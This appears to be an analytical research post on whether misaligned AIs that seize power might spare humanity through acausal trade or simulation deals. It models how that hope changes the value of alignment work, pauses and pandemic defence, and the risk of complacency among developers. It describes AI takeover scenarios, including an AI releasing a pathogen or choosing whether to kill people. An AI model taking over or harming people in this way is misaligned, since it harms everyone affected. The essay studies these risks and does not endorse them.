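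An AI might also spare people for reasons unrelated to distant civilizations, such as caring slightly about people. Suppose it does so half the time, and that acausal trade rescues people in 30 percent of the remaining cases. With *s* at 0.8, the chance of kindness alone lowers the value of alignment work to 0.6, and adding the chance of trade lowers it to 0.48. Trade removes only 0.12, half as much as it would without the chance of kindness, because in half the cases where trade could have rescued people, the AI would have spared them anyway.

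### When more success means more rescuers

So far *r* has been fixed. But the civilizations that would pay for a rescue are the ones that aligned their AIs, and if none of them do, nobody can pay. The simplest way to include this is to suppose that *r* is proportional to the share of similar worlds that succeed, and that humanity's own chance of success equals that share. Then *r* = *kp* for some constant *k*, and the expected value becomes

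*p* + (1 − *p*)*kps*.

The value of raising *p* slightly is the derivative of this expression, 1 + *ks*(1 − 2*p*). The 1 is the direct gain from success. Some of the worlds that now succeed would have been rescued anyway, which subtracts *kps*, but the worlds that still fail have more potential rescuers, which adds *ks*(1 − *p*). If *p* is below one half, this gain is larger than the loss, so the possibility of rescue makes alignment work more valuable.

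The table compares the two cases for *k* = 1 and *s* = 0.8. A value of 1 is what the work would be worth if rescue were impossible.

| Chance of success *p* | Chance of rescue *r* | Value of work if *r* stays fixed | Value of work if *r* rises with *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

For someone who thinks success is 30 percent likely, the same hope of rescue would lower the value of alignment work by a quarter in one case and raise it by a third in the other.

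But *r* may well rise more slowly than *p*. A year's delay would take about 9 × 10⁻⁸ of each survivor's resources if one world in ten succeeds, and 4 × 10⁻⁸ if one in five does. A civilization willing to give up the smaller amount would probably give up the larger one too, so doubling the number of successes might hardly change the chance of rescue. Matolcsi plans for something like this in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, where survivors who found that their own odds had been poor would run more simulations to compensate.

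In other cases, rescue raises the value of alignment work only if a 1 percent rise in the number of successes raises the chance of rescue, *r*, by more than *p*/(1 − *p*) percent. When *r* is proportional to *p*, it also rises by 1 percent, so the break-even point is *p* = 0.5. If *r* rises by only a tenth of a percent for each 1 percent rise in successes, the break-even point falls to *p* = 1/11, or about 9 percent. Extra successes therefore matter most when successes are so rare that the survivors barely have enough resources for a rescue. Where survivors are plentiful, *r* barely changes with *p*, and the discount for a fixed *r* is about right.

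### Causal and evidential reasoning

The gain from extra rescuers also depends on a connection between worlds, because people on Earth can work to raise their own chance of success, but the civilizations that might rescue them are elsewhere.

*Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* presents a formal model for weighing alignment work against other projects. The model covers many agents, which can be AIs on one planet or whole civilizations, and sorts them by whether they share our values and whether they cooperate. Each project changes only one agent. If that agent controls a fraction *F* of all resources, raising its chance of having our values by some amount raises the overall share of agents with our values by only *F* times that amount. With a million civilizations with equal resources, raising our own chance of success by one percentage point raises the overall share by a millionth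 of a percentage point.

A causal reasoner will not count extra rescuers as a benefit of her work, because she cannot affect whether other civilizations succeed. If she expects a rescue, perhaps because she thinks the AI may believe it is in a simulation, she should use the table column where *r* stays fixed.

An evidential reasoner treats her own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. Suppose people here read the arguments about rescue and still work hard on alignment. Similar people elsewhere are probably reading similar arguments, so this is evidence that they will work hard too, and that more survivors will be able to carry out rescues. Easing off would be evidence of the opposite. An updateless reasoner reaches the same conclusion, because a policy of working hard improves the odds in every world where people follow it and leaves more survivors to rescue the worlds that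 still fail.

Success here doesn't have to be perfect evidence of success elsewhere for rescue to raise the value of alignment work. In the table's row for *p* = 0.3, rescue takes 0.24 off the value of the work and extra rescuers add at most 0.56, so rescue raises the value if each point of success gained here is evidence of at least 0.43 points gained elsewhere. That condition is hard to meet, because much of what decides whether a project succeeds is luck, and a lucky discovery in one laboratory is poor evidence about laboratories on other planets. A general decision to take the danger seriously is better evidence, especially about branches of reality that split from ours recently. *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* leaves out evidential effects on cooperation, and nobody in the debate over Matolcsi's post tried to estimate how strong the connection is.

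Someone who reasons causally and has survival-focused values has a case for discounting the value of alignment work by up to a quarter. Someone with the same values who reasons evidentially might discount it less, or not discount it at all and work harder.

### Habryka's multiplier

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, where Matolcsi published his proposal, doubted that the possibility of rescue could affect what people should do now. In the comments under the post, he described rescue as a "potential multiplier on our success via returns from trade" that leaves the ranking of possible worlds unchanged. He argued that someone who cares about the long-run future should want humanity to control as much of it as possible, whether to use directly or to trade for influence in worlds where humanity lost, and that in either case people should work on solving alignment today. He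 therefore thought the details of such trades were interesting but not urgent.

Later in the thread he argued more forcefully that trading cannot increase humanity's overall share. Humanity can trade what it controls in one part of reality for something in another, and AIs may take a cut. He concluded that anyone pessimistic about alignment should be just as pessimistic after hearing about acausal trade.

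The model supports part of this. When *r* = *kp*, the expected value can be rewritten as

*p* × [1 + *ks*(1 − *p*)],

which is the chance of success times a multiplier. If *p* is zero, there is nothing to multiply, and rescue adds nothing. The ranking of outcomes is also as Habryka described it. As long as a rescued world is worth less than an aligned one, success is better than rescue and rescue is better than extinction, so no hope of rescue, however strong, could make failure the better result.

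Rescue isn't a multiplier, though, if the rescuers are civilizations whose success doesn't depend on ours. A commenter replying to Habryka thought more competent aliens might save some humans even if every species much like ours failed. In that case the future would be worth *rs*, or 0.24 with the survival-focused numbers, even if *p* were zero. Habryka disagreed about the aliens but said he hadn't thought very hard about it.

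The ranking of projects can also change even when the ranking of outcomes doesn't. Suppose one project raises the chance of alignment by a percentage point, and another adds 0.009 to the value of the future in a way that has nothing to do with AI. Without rescue, the alignment project adds 0.01 and is better. With the discount of about a quarter, it adds 0.0076 and is worse, although aligned worlds are still better than rescued ones and rescued ones better than dead ones. Habryka can ignore this possibility more easily than people with other values can, because he cares mostly about the long-term future and the total resources put to good use, which makes the discount a few parts in a billion.

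### How much depends on values

Greenblatt drew the opposite conclusion about ordinary morality, writing in the same thread that "common sense moral views should care less about AI takeover" because of arguments like Matolcsi's. He meant that there is a reasonable chance that many people would not be killed, without counting copies of people in simulations. He thought the trade could save real lives even on the view that only one universe is real and nothing outside it matters, because the AI would be unsure which universe was the real one.

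Greenblatt doesn't hold these views. He told Habryka that he too cares mostly about the long-term future and how much of the universe's resources go to good use. He wrote in an EA Forum comment that preventing unaligned AIs from controlling resources makes sense from that kind of longtermist perspective. So he was not arguing that he or people who share his priorities should do less alignment work.

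Habryka replied that common sense is less focused on the survival of people now alive than Greenblatt supposed. He wrote that a few billion deaths would set the world's population back by a few decades, which nearly everyone would consider much less bad than the end of humanity's future. He said he had hardly ever met anyone who cared only about people alive today, and that most people think humanity should be a good steward of what comes after it.

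Greenblatt accepted that people care about the future but doubted that they care in proportion to its size. He wasn't sure, but he didn't think people would typically call it extremely bad if an AI eventually left humans in control of Earth and the solar system and took the rest of the universe. He also thought humanity could probably get the solar system through trade.

Neither Greenblatt nor Habryka had survey evidence. Greenblatt seems right that few people would grieve if humanity never settled other galaxies. Most of what people want for humanity's future, such as grandchildren and a living planet, would still exist in the world that Matolcsi wants the AI to allow. But Habryka's point about stewardship applies to humanity's power to decide its own future as well as to the number of people. Humanity would have lost that power, and a person could care a great deal about the loss without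 caring about galaxies. If half of what that person values is survival and the other half is things that a takeover would permanently destroy, *s* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and alignment work keeps 0.88 of its value.

Matolcsi is similarly divided. He describes his values as a "moral parliament" with several factions. One wants the deal because it doesn't want his friends and their children to die. Another is utilitarian and has no interest in the deal. He has become more sympathetic to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, but he still gives a lot of weight to common-sense morality. His discount would depend on how he weighs the factions. If each gets half the votes, the discount is about 12 percent. If he instead uses the utilitarian faction's estimate of the stakes, the wider universe outweighs everything else and the discount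 disappears.

If sparing people delays the AI by a year, the survivors have to give it more than 150 galaxies' worth of resources in return for one inhabited planet. Matolcsi agrees that a total utilitarian should consider this a bad deal. If most of the people who controlled a successful civilization thought this way, fewer of them would make the trade, and *r* would be lower for everyone, including those who care mainly about survival.

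### When a discount would change anyone's plans

Even someone who accepts the full discount might not need to change her work. If alignment work keeps 76 percent of its value, she should switch only if her next-best option was already worth more than 76 percent as much. Suppose she thinks a year of alignment work does 100 units of good and a year of pandemic prevention, which she assumes the discount doesn't affect, does 60. After the discount, alignment work still does more good, at 76 units to 60. If pandemic prevention did 80, she would now have a reason to switch, but the choice would already have been close before she heard of acausal trade.

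The discount is also no reason to delay alignment work, because it reduces the value of this year's work and next year's by the same factor. For the same reason, it doesn't change which of two alignment projects a laboratory should fund first, unless one of them would also help after a failure.

A society dividing a budget, unlike one person choosing a job, can move a little money at a time. Suppose it splits its spending equally between alignment and something equally valuable, and each doubling of spending on either does the same amount of further good. If alignment loses 24 percent of its value, the best split moves from 50–50 to about 43–57. *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* assumes instead that returns are constant, partly because nobody can tell in advance whether extra hours of research will lead to a breakthrough or to nothing. Under that assumption, the next dollar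 should all go to whichever project is better, so a small discount matters only if the two were almost tied.

That model was designed to compare alignment with work on cooperation, meaning attempts to help powerful AIs gain more from trade and lose less through conflict. It multiplies the value of each kind of work by the same small fraction, the share of all resources that our own AI or civilization controls, so the size of that share doesn't affect which is better. It also multiplies the value of cooperation work aimed at misaligned AIs by the chance that alignment fails, so this work could appeal to someone who thinks failure is likely. But a strong case for it would come from that high chance of failure, and the hope of rescue would strengthen that case only modestly, if at all.

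Other candidates overlap with alignment. Wiblin, who interviews people about large global problems, reports a guest's view that the character of AI models is among the most important and neglected influences on how the arrival of superintelligence goes. The guest also thinks that making AIs risk-averse could greatly reduce the danger of a takeover. To the extent that this work is valuable because it prevents takeovers, the hope of rescue lowers its value by the same proportion as alignment's, so the work doesn't become more valuable relative to alignment.

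A quarter is also small compared with the other uncertainties. Raising the estimated chance of takeover from 10 to 20 percent doubles the stakes of alignment work, a much larger change than rescue could make. Rescue should therefore change the decision only for someone who cares mostly about survival, thinks rescue has a high chance of happening, and was already close to choosing other work.

### Can anyone doubt rescue and still do the work?

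Matolcsi and Greenblatt also used the value of alignment work as an argument for rescue. They started from Soares's guess that, if humanity fails, the branches in which the same people survive will have less than 2⁻⁷⁵ of the measure. Matolcsi asked why, in that case, Soares was working on AI. If the outcome is so firmly fixed, he might do more good by earning money and donating it to charities that hand out malaria bednets.

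Matolcsi also anticipated that Soares might say his choices are connected with those of similar people in other worlds, some of which really are on the edge between success and failure. But Soares had made light of such connections when Matolcsi claimed that humanity's willingness to give something in return would be part of what saved it. Soares compared this to a child who sees a fireman pull a woman from a burning building and says that he would do the same if he were big and strong. Matolcsi argued that a connection that weak can't justify a career in AI safety, and that one strong enough to do so should also be strong enough for an insurance deal with the people in those worlds.

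He then tried to put a limit on what one person could achieve, arguing that quantum chance settled whether Soares or some less able sibling was born. So if 50 years of quantum chance can't change the odds of success by more than 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's life's work can't either. Soares answered that he had been thinking of years, not decades.

Matolcsi thought the argument also worked for a single year. Each year, someone as important to alignment as Soares has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, falling seriously ill or losing their career to scandal, and many more people lose a few weeks to minor illness. A branch luckier than 90 percent of the others might therefore contain a hundredth of a year more of such work than a typical branch. If such a small share of branches survives, this extra work can't raise the chance of success by more than about 2⁻⁷². Matolcsi estimated that a full year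 of Soares's work then can't raise it by more than about 2⁻⁶², or one in 5 quintillion.

How bad that is again depends on values. If 8 billion lives are at stake, a year of work would save about two billionths of a life, and bednets would do far more good. If the future could hold 10³⁰ people, the same year would be worth about 200 billion lives. Matolcsi accepted that such stakes could make the work worthwhile at these odds, but said that if the probability were 2⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares should work on malaria.

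Greenblatt offered a narrower version. He guessed that Soares was 35 and supposed that the chance of a takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. A much smaller effect would be surprising for someone who chose this work. A single quantum event 35 years ago could have decided whether a person as useful as Soares was born. One such event can therefore reduce the risk by one in 10 billion, and 75 can surely reduce it by at least as much, which makes success vastly more common than 2⁻⁷⁵. For branches that split only ten years ago, Greenblatt imagined about ten quantum events that spare Soares an illness and give him one more week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so the risk falls by about one in 10 trillion.

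Greenblatt admitted that the argument was messy. Soares might be very helpful if the problem is of one kind and no help if it is of another, and the one-in-10-billion figure averages over both possibilities. But rescue depends on how many branches succeed in the actual world.

Soares's reply relied on the same distinction as his main objection to rescue. He argued that people don't know, for example, how readily the public responds to argument or how sensibly governments would act if public opinion changed, but that this ignorance has little to do with the measure of the successful branches. He asked whether Matolcsi would give up on a fully deterministic universe just because its fate was already fixed. Ben Pace, another participant in the discussion, also suspected that the two sides were confusing ignorance with measure.

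A medical case shows the difference. Suppose a patient has one of two infections, and the doctor can't tell which. A drug nearly always cures the first and almost never cures the second. The doctor should give the drug because it may well save the patient. If the patient dies anyway, she almost certainly had the second infection, which hardly anyone survives, but the doctor still had a good reason to give the drug.

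One commenter thought that this kind of picture still counted against alignment work. In their view, people should buy bednets if alignment is almost impossible, and work on the other ways humanity might destroy itself if alignment is nearly sure to succeed, but they believed the real odds were closer to even. Another thought that if many others were making the same decision, a person could have a reason to do alignment work even if their own contribution was too small to matter, much as people have a reason to vote.

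The doctor's drug is useful because one of the infections responds to it. Alignment work likewise needs some worlds in which effort makes a difference, and Soares agreed that those worlds give his choices meaning. Suppose he thinks there is a 15 percent chance that alignment is so easy that nearly every branch succeeds, an 80 percent chance that it is so hard that nearly every branch fails, and a 5 percent chance of a middle case in which half succeed and effort matters. If a career of work would raise the chance of success in the middle case by one in a million, it would raise the overall chance by one in 20 million, which is worth about 400 lives on a survival-focused view.

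If humanity fails, there is a 97 percent chance that alignment was hard and that survivors from our own branches are too rare to help, because the hard case accounts for 80 percentage points of the chance of failure and the middle case for 2.5. Soares can therefore expect almost no rescue from other versions of humanity and still have a good reason to do his work. He was not sure of the hard case, so Matolcsi and Greenblatt's argument, which requires that certainty, does not succeed against him.

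However, he can't consistently put the chance of rescue at zero. In the remaining 3 percent of failures, survivors are as common as failures and have ample resources for the trade, though the AI might still refuse it. Someone who finds the middle case more likely will expect rescue more often, but will also find alignment work more useful. If the middle case has a 50 percent chance instead of 5, the same career does ten times as much to raise the chance of success. Even if every failure in the middle case ended in rescue, and rescue removed four-fifths of the value of preventing failure, the career would still be worth twice as much as it was at 5 percent with no hope of rescue.

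## Relying on other civilizations, and shifting effort between risks

If civilizations would rescue one another, people on each planet might be tempted to leave the hard work to the others. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because you expect to be protected from the consequences. This kind of insurance pool could create moral hazard even among people who reason correctly.

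### Three planets

In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt explained the pool using planets whose people each see a 50 percent chance of takeover. Suppose there are three such planets with independent fates, and any planet that succeeds can save the other two. Everyone dies only if all three fail, with probability 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. People on each planet therefore have an 87.5 percent chance of living, compared with 50 percent on their own.

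Suppose people on one planet make less effort and their chance of success drops from 50 to 40 percent. Without the pool, their chance of living would fall by 10 percentage points. In the pool, the chance that all three planets fail rises to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent, so their chance of living falls by only 2.5 points, to 85 percent. People on the other two planets also lose 2.5 points, though they worked as hard as before. If all three planets make less effort, the chance of living falls to 78.4 percent.

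People might slacken because building AI quickly brings cures and wealth sooner. Suppose they value this as much as 5 points of survival. Slackening would lose them 10 points outside the pool, but only 2.5 inside it, or 3.6 if the other two planets have already slackened. So people in the pool who consider only their own planet will slacken whatever the others do. If all three planets slacken, each gets the equivalent of 83.4 points, compared with 87.5 if they all work hard.

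The pool is still worth joining, because each planet's own chance of success would have to fall to about 21 percent before its inhabitants were as likely to die as careful people with no pool. But these figures measure only survival. A planet that fails and is rescued loses everything beyond Earth or its equivalent, so someone who cares mainly about resources would lose the full 10 points by reducing their effort and has almost no temptation to do so.

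### What would discourage free-riding

People on the three planets may reason so similarly that if one planet slackens, the others probably do too. With perfect correlation, slackening lowers the chance that at least one planet succeeds from 87.5 to 78.4 percent, and a 5-point benefit no longer justifies it. A much weaker correlation is enough to cancel that benefit. If slackening here means that each of the other planets has a 40 percent chance of slackening, the expected loss is already about 5 points.

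Only an evidential or updateless reasoner would count this loss, since our slackening doesn't cause other civilizations to slacken. But a civilization needs the same kind of reasoning to honor the pool. The civilizations most able to form a pool therefore also have the most reason not to abuse it, although civilizations that make similar choices about honoring the pool won't necessarily make similar choices about slackening.

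In Greenblatt's version of the pool, members would put at least a thousandth of their resources toward rescuing those "who would have actually gone through with the agreement." This condition excludes a civilization that would have refused to contribute if it had won, but not one that was careless about AI and would have contributed willingly. To discourage carelessness, the rescuers would also have to consider effort. If they saved only planets that had worked hard, slackening would reduce a planet's chance of survival from 87.5 percent to 40 percent.

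They could also charge reckless members more. Greenblatt noted that civilizations at greater risk would have to pay higher rates than more competent ones. James Faville, another commenter, suggested that in setting such rates, trading partners might consider a civilization's physical history but ignore some of the logical facts that determined whether it succeeded. If those facts include how hard alignment is, members would be insured against alignment turning out to be hard, but any recklessness in their history would still raise their rates.

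However, higher rates would hardly deter anyone, because the amounts are so small. If a planet's chance of success falls from 50 to 40 percent, the fair amount for it to give after a success rises by half. If sparing people takes a hundred-millionth of an AI's resources, the planet would give 1.5 hundred-millionths of its own resources instead of 1.

None of these conditions apply to charity, which both Greenblatt and Soares thought was more likely than insurance to save anyone. Soares pointed out that people who imagine rescuing doomed aliens don't usually require the aliens to have been willing to do the same for them. Kind rescuers would probably not let children die just because their governments had been careless, which makes charity easier to exploit than insurance.

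### When the planets fail together

The 87.5 percent figure assumes that the planets' fates are independent, which Soares doubted in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. The three-planet example can show how much this matters, though the numbers here are illustrative and do not come from the debate.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy for everyone or hard for everyone. Each planet has a 90 percent chance of success if it is easy and a 10 percent chance if it is hard, so its overall chance is 50 percent. Reducing effort lowers a planet's chance by 10 points in either case, to 80 percent or zero. The table gives the chance that at least one planet succeeds and can rescue the rest.

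| Pool | All work hard | One slackens | All slacken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 independent planets | 87.5% | 85.0% | 78.4% |
| 10 independent planets | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 3 planets, shared difficulty | 63.5% | 59.4% | 49.6% |
| 10 planets, shared difficulty | 82.6% | 80.6% | 50.0% |

If the planets' fates are independent, then when one planet fails, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of the other two has succeeded. If the problem is similarly difficult for all of them, the chance is only 27 percent, because one planet's failure suggests that the problem was hard for everyone. If all three planets reduce their efforts, they do slightly worse than a careful planet outside any pool.

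Adding planets helps as long as some of them can succeed in the hard case. If one in a thousand does, a group of three has only a 0.3 percent chance of containing a rescuer, but a group of ten thousand almost certainly contains one. Greenblatt's argument therefore needs a large pool. In a large pool of independent planets, the chance of survival falls very little even if every planet reduces its effort. If the planets share the same difficulty, reducing effort everywhere removes the few successes they were all relying on in the hard case. For ten planets, the chance of survival then falls by about 33 percentage points, compared with half a point if they are independent.

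These losses depend on effort making a difference when alignment is hard. If relaxing instead cut each planet's chance by a fifth, from 90 to 72 percent when alignment is easy and from 10 to 8 percent when it is hard, the chance that at least one of three planets succeeds would still be 60 percent even if all three relaxed. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. But if the planets share the same difficulty, a civilization that relaxes because it trusts the 87.5 percent figure is taking a much larger risk than it thinks.

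### Choosing strategies at random

If every planet chooses the strategy that looks best, and it fails for a reason that holds everywhere, nobody will be left to rescue anyone. Under a proposal that grew out of this debate in May 2025, each planet would instead choose its strategy partly at random, so that at least a few would survive.

In the author's example, people on Earth would draw a random number on a date agreed beforehand. If it fell in the top 5 percent, they would all adopt the very pessimistic strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work. They would follow the two men's advice with less argument and more urgency. If Soares and Yudkowsky told someone that her AI laboratory did more harm than good, she would quit. More reluctant people could insist on a threshold of the top 1 percent.

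The proposal contains no estimate of how much this would help, but a made-up case gives an idea. Suppose the usual strategy works on every planet in 60 percent of cases, only the pessimistic strategy works in another 20 percent, and nothing works in the rest. If every planet follows the usual strategy, 60 percent of them survive on average. If 5 percent of planets switch and rescue always works, the average rises to 80 percent. The share of planets that succeed by themselves falls from 60 to 58 percent, because the strategy the 5 percent switched to usually fails.

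Randomizing can still be worthwhile when rescue is unreliable. If rescue works only 30 percent of the time when successful planets are available to provide the resources, the average is about 65 percent. Randomizing breaks even if rescue works about 9 percent of the time. Rescue would also take few resources. When only the pessimistic strategy works, each successful planet has 19 failed ones to rescue, and compensating for a year's delay per rescue would take about two ten-millionths of its resources in total.

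A resource-focused person would reject this exchange, since it gives up 2 points of control over the universe for survival on single planets. The proposal's author expected a similar objection from total utilitarians, because randomizing makes it more likely that someone survives but lowers the expected number of happy lives. The author replied that randomizing might also prevent a lot of suffering. If no civilization survived, misaligned AIs might simulate vast numbers of histories full of suffering, but even a few survivors could trade with them to reduce it. A misaligned AI would lose only a little accuracy by making its simulations less painful.

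One reader asked what decision theory would make it coherent for a civilization, which is made up of many people's behavior and expectations, to choose its strategy at random. The author explained that "civilization" meant the individuals on a planet, but this doesn't solve the problem because nobody on Earth can commit every laboratory and government to the result of a draw. Anyone who drew a strategy she thought was worse would also have a strong reason to ignore the result.

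The reader also doubted that an AI or anyone else would value a particular person's brain state much, and found it hard to follow arguments in which more than a few percent of people were revived. The author answered that reviving people could take very little energy. If a simulated brain used a ten-millionth of the power of a real one, 8 billion minds would need about 16,000 watts, which the author compared to running an electric car. A surviving civilization could then run a thousand copies of a population that had died on 999 of every thousand Earths. Even if revival took this little energy, it's possible that nobody would want to do it, or that the copies wouldn't make up for the dead.

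Randomizing also adds less than the example suggests because, as the author acknowledged, history already varies from world to world. Planets with different politics and early discoveries will try different things without any draw. For branches that split from ours after the date was set, the draw would differ only if it used physical randomness, such as a quantum measurement, because an ordinary computer program started in the same state would produce the same number in every branch.

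People can get some of the same benefit without believing in rescue by funding several approaches to alignment on one planet. Choosing a strategy at random adds to this only when the strategies exclude each other, as racing ahead and stopping do.

### Which disasters rescue could cover

Matolcsi's offer requires a recipient that can weigh ten planets against one and accept, as a misaligned AI could. A virus can't respond to an offer, so this one does nothing for people who die in an engineered pandemic. It also does nothing for people who die in a nuclear war that humans start and fight without any AI gaining control. Human leaders could in principle respond to a reward, but the simulators in Matolcsi's plan test AIs that have already taken over. This limit follows from how the trade works, but the people debating the trade did not discuss what it meant for other risks.

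A commenter called TsviBT described a scheme that would cover more kinds of catastrophe. Aligned AIs would simulate many possible worlds, look for humans about to be killed "by anything, really," and take them out of the simulation to live in the real world. Soares's idea that survivors could recreate dead civilizations themselves has the same advantage. These schemes would work as well after a pandemic as after a takeover, so they give no reason to prioritize preventing one over the other. But they would leave the original planet dead, and many people who care about survival wouldn't count a copy living elsewhere as a rescue.

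Even in a takeover, the trade protects only people still alive once the AI has won, because it gives the AI little reason to hold back before then.

### Comparing the risks

The expected-value model used earlier for alignment work can also compare preventing takeover with preventing other disasters. This comparison is an inference, and its numbers are only illustrative. As before, a survival-focused person values a rescued world at 0.8 and puts the chance of rescue at 30 percent. In the example, humanity has a 50 percent chance of aligning its AI, and the other disaster would kill everyone before powerful AI arrives.

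For her, a takeover leaves an expected value of 0.24, so preventing one gains 0.76. Preventing a pandemic that would have killed everyone gains the expected value of a future that still faces the danger from AI. Hope of rescue raises this gain from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.62.

| Disaster prevented | Survival-focused, no rescue | Survival-focused, 30% chance of rescue | Resource-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
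| AI takeover | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Extinction before powerful AI | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Suppose the survival-focused person can work on either pandemics or AI alignment. Without rescue, she should choose pandemics if she can remove at least two points of extinction risk that way for every point of takeover risk she could remove by working on alignment. With rescue, she needs to remove only about 1.2 points. If she thinks humanity has more than about a 68 percent chance of aligning its AI, a point of extinction risk from a pandemic matters more to her than a point of takeover risk.

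Pandemics and wars that leave most people alive strengthen her case for changing jobs, because she counts every life lost. But the size of each risk and how easily she could reduce it still matter more than the hope of rescue. If she thinks takeover is ten times as likely as extinction by pandemic, and a year's work would remove the same fraction of either risk, alignment work is still about twelve times as valuable as pandemic work.

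The same hope barely affects a resource-focused person, who may already have a reason to worry more about takeover than about human extinction from other causes. Greenblatt wrote in the comments that a misaligned takeover seemed worse to him than extinction through something like a biological disaster. He thought that primates or other close relatives of humans would very probably evolve into another intelligent civilization, and he felt better about that civilization than about the AIs. If such a successor appeared half the time and did as well as humanity would have, the 0.50 in the table would fall to 0.25. This argument doesn't matter to a survival-focused person, because her friends and their children would still be dead.

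### Protecting people during a takeover

If rescue is possible, work on defending against pandemics becomes more valuable to the survival-focused person. Vaccines, early detection of new diseases and well-stocked shelters could keep some people alive if an AI released a pathogen on its way to power. This would only delay their deaths if the AI meant to kill everyone afterwards, but they could live out their lives if it spared them.

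Suppose such measures would reduce deaths during a takeover from half the population to 40 percent. With an even chance of takeover and a 30 percent chance that the AI then spares the survivors, they would save an expected 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015 of the population. Raising the chance of alignment by two points would save about as many people. The estimate is generous, because an AI able to take over might get past any defense people could build. But the measures would also help in a pandemic caused by humans, where their value wouldn't depend on rescue.

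### Slowing AI development

Matolcsi would like humanity to stop building more general and powerful AIs for a very long time, until a smarter and better-coordinated generation can decide whether to try again. His proposal is a fallback if that doesn't happen. But hope of rescue weakens the survival-focused case for a pause more than it weakens the case for alignment research, because a pause has drawbacks that rescue wouldn't reduce. People would keep dying of diseases that an aligned AI might cure, and humanity would spend longer exposed to pandemics and wars.

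Suppose a pause would raise the chance of alignment from 50 to 55 percent. With no hope of rescue, someone focused on survival should accept the pause if it adds less than about a 9 percent chance that something else kills everyone first. With a fixed 30 percent chance of rescue, that limit falls to about 6 percent. If the chance of rescue instead rises in proportion to humanity's chance of success, because similar civilizations are pausing too, the limit is about 7 percent.

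For a resource-focused person, the limit stays at about 9 percent whether or not he believes in rescue. If he agrees with Greenblatt about what might evolve after humans, and again gives a successor a 50 percent chance, the limit rises to about 17 percent. He could then favor a pause that the survival-focused person would refuse, even if they agreed on every probability.

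## Whether the hope makes people complacent

The people in the examples so far reduce their effort only as far as the odds of rescue justify. Real people might relax much more, or relax without working out the odds at all.

Moral hazard can arise even when people reason well. A shopkeeper with theft insurance may stop paying for a night guard. Her decision may be sound, since the guard now costs her more than he saves her, but the insurer has to pay for more burglaries. In acausal rescue, the insurer is a distant civilization that would hardly notice the resources it gave up. Most of the harm from carelessness would fall on other people on Earth.

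Suppose a takeover would cause a loss *L*, and someone believes rescue would remove a fraction *d* of it. She will take as much care as she would if the loss were only (1 − *d*)*L*. For a survival-focused person who accepts a high estimate of rescue, *d* is about 0.24. If *d* is right given her values, taking less care is justified. If she puts *d* too high, she is complacent, because she takes too little care even by her own standards.

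A company that had already decided to build a dangerous AI might also use the hope of rescue as an excuse. This wouldn't be moral hazard, because the hope wouldn't change how careful the company was. The excuse does harm if it persuades a regulator or a worried employee who would otherwise have stopped the project.

### Who might relax

Complacency makes a takeover more likely only if people hear the argument for rescue, believe it, relax more than it justifies, and hold positions where their care affects the risk.

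Few members of the public will hear of acausal rescue, since the debate has taken place mostly on LessWrong and similar sites and takes some patience with decision theory to follow. Complacency would also change little of what most people do, because they do nothing about AI takeover beyond, perhaps, supporting regulation. That support may not depend much on fear of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the least mobilizing theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential. Someone who wants AI regulated for her children's sake would keep most of her reasons if she learned that a misaligned AI might spare the Earth.

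Alignment researchers are much more likely to know the argument. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi reminded one critic that he had linked many people to Soares's 2022 rebuttal, so the hope had apparently come up often enough to need a standard answer. Researchers disagree about whether to believe the argument, and one commenter dismissed such proposals as "wishful thinking." Those who believe it have often estimated how likely rescue is, so they are less likely to overreact badly. If one of them relaxed too much anyway, the field would lose part of one person's work.

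At the companies that build the most powerful AIs, a few people decide when to train and release a model, so a small change in their attitude could matter a lot. They also stand to gain from going ahead, so they have a motive to believe reassuring arguments. They could be reassured without following the argument about distant civilizations, because its conclusion, that an AI would probably leave people alive, is easy to repeat on its own.

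Policymakers would probably hear that short version too, perhaps from a lobbyist. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* describes a similar worry that governments and industries would have less incentive to cut emissions if they could cool the planet by other means. But a government can pay for a cooling program and announce it to voters. Relying on acausal rescue would be harder to defend to them, because it depends on the idea that aliens might reward an AI that had overthrown the government. Policymakers are more likely to take risks with AI for economic growth or military advantage, and the hope of rescue would add little to those motives.

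Developers are therefore the group to worry about most. The public and policymakers matter mainly because they could restrain developers but might accept a bad excuse not to.

### A developer's risk limit

Suppose a developer will release a new model only if the expected loss from a takeover is below that of a 1 percent chance of losing everything. If it believes that rescue would remove 24 percent of the loss, it will count each percentage point of takeover risk as only 0.76 points. It will then accept a takeover risk of up to 0.01/0.76, or about 1.32 percent, instead of 1 percent.

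If the developer is right about rescue, the expected loss is still 1 percent by the developer's own standards. But for someone who cares mainly about resources, the expected loss has risen by nearly a third, because a rescued Earth is worth almost nothing compared with the resources the AI keeps.

If the developer is wrong and no rescue comes, the loss is higher by everyone's standards. If a takeover would kill all 8 billion people alive, the extra 0.32 percentage points amount to about 25 million expected deaths. More generally, let *b* be the developer's estimate of the chance of rescue, *r* the true chance, and *s* the value of a rescued world. The expected loss is then (1 − *rs*)/(1 − *bs*) times the limit. The table uses *s* = 0.8 and gives losses as a share of everything at stake.

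| Chance of rescue the developer believes in | Takeover risk it accepts | Expected loss if the true chance is 30% | Expected loss if the true chance is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0.76% | 1.00% |
| 30% | 1.32% | 1.00% | 1.32% |
| 60% | 1.92% | 1.46% | 1.92% |
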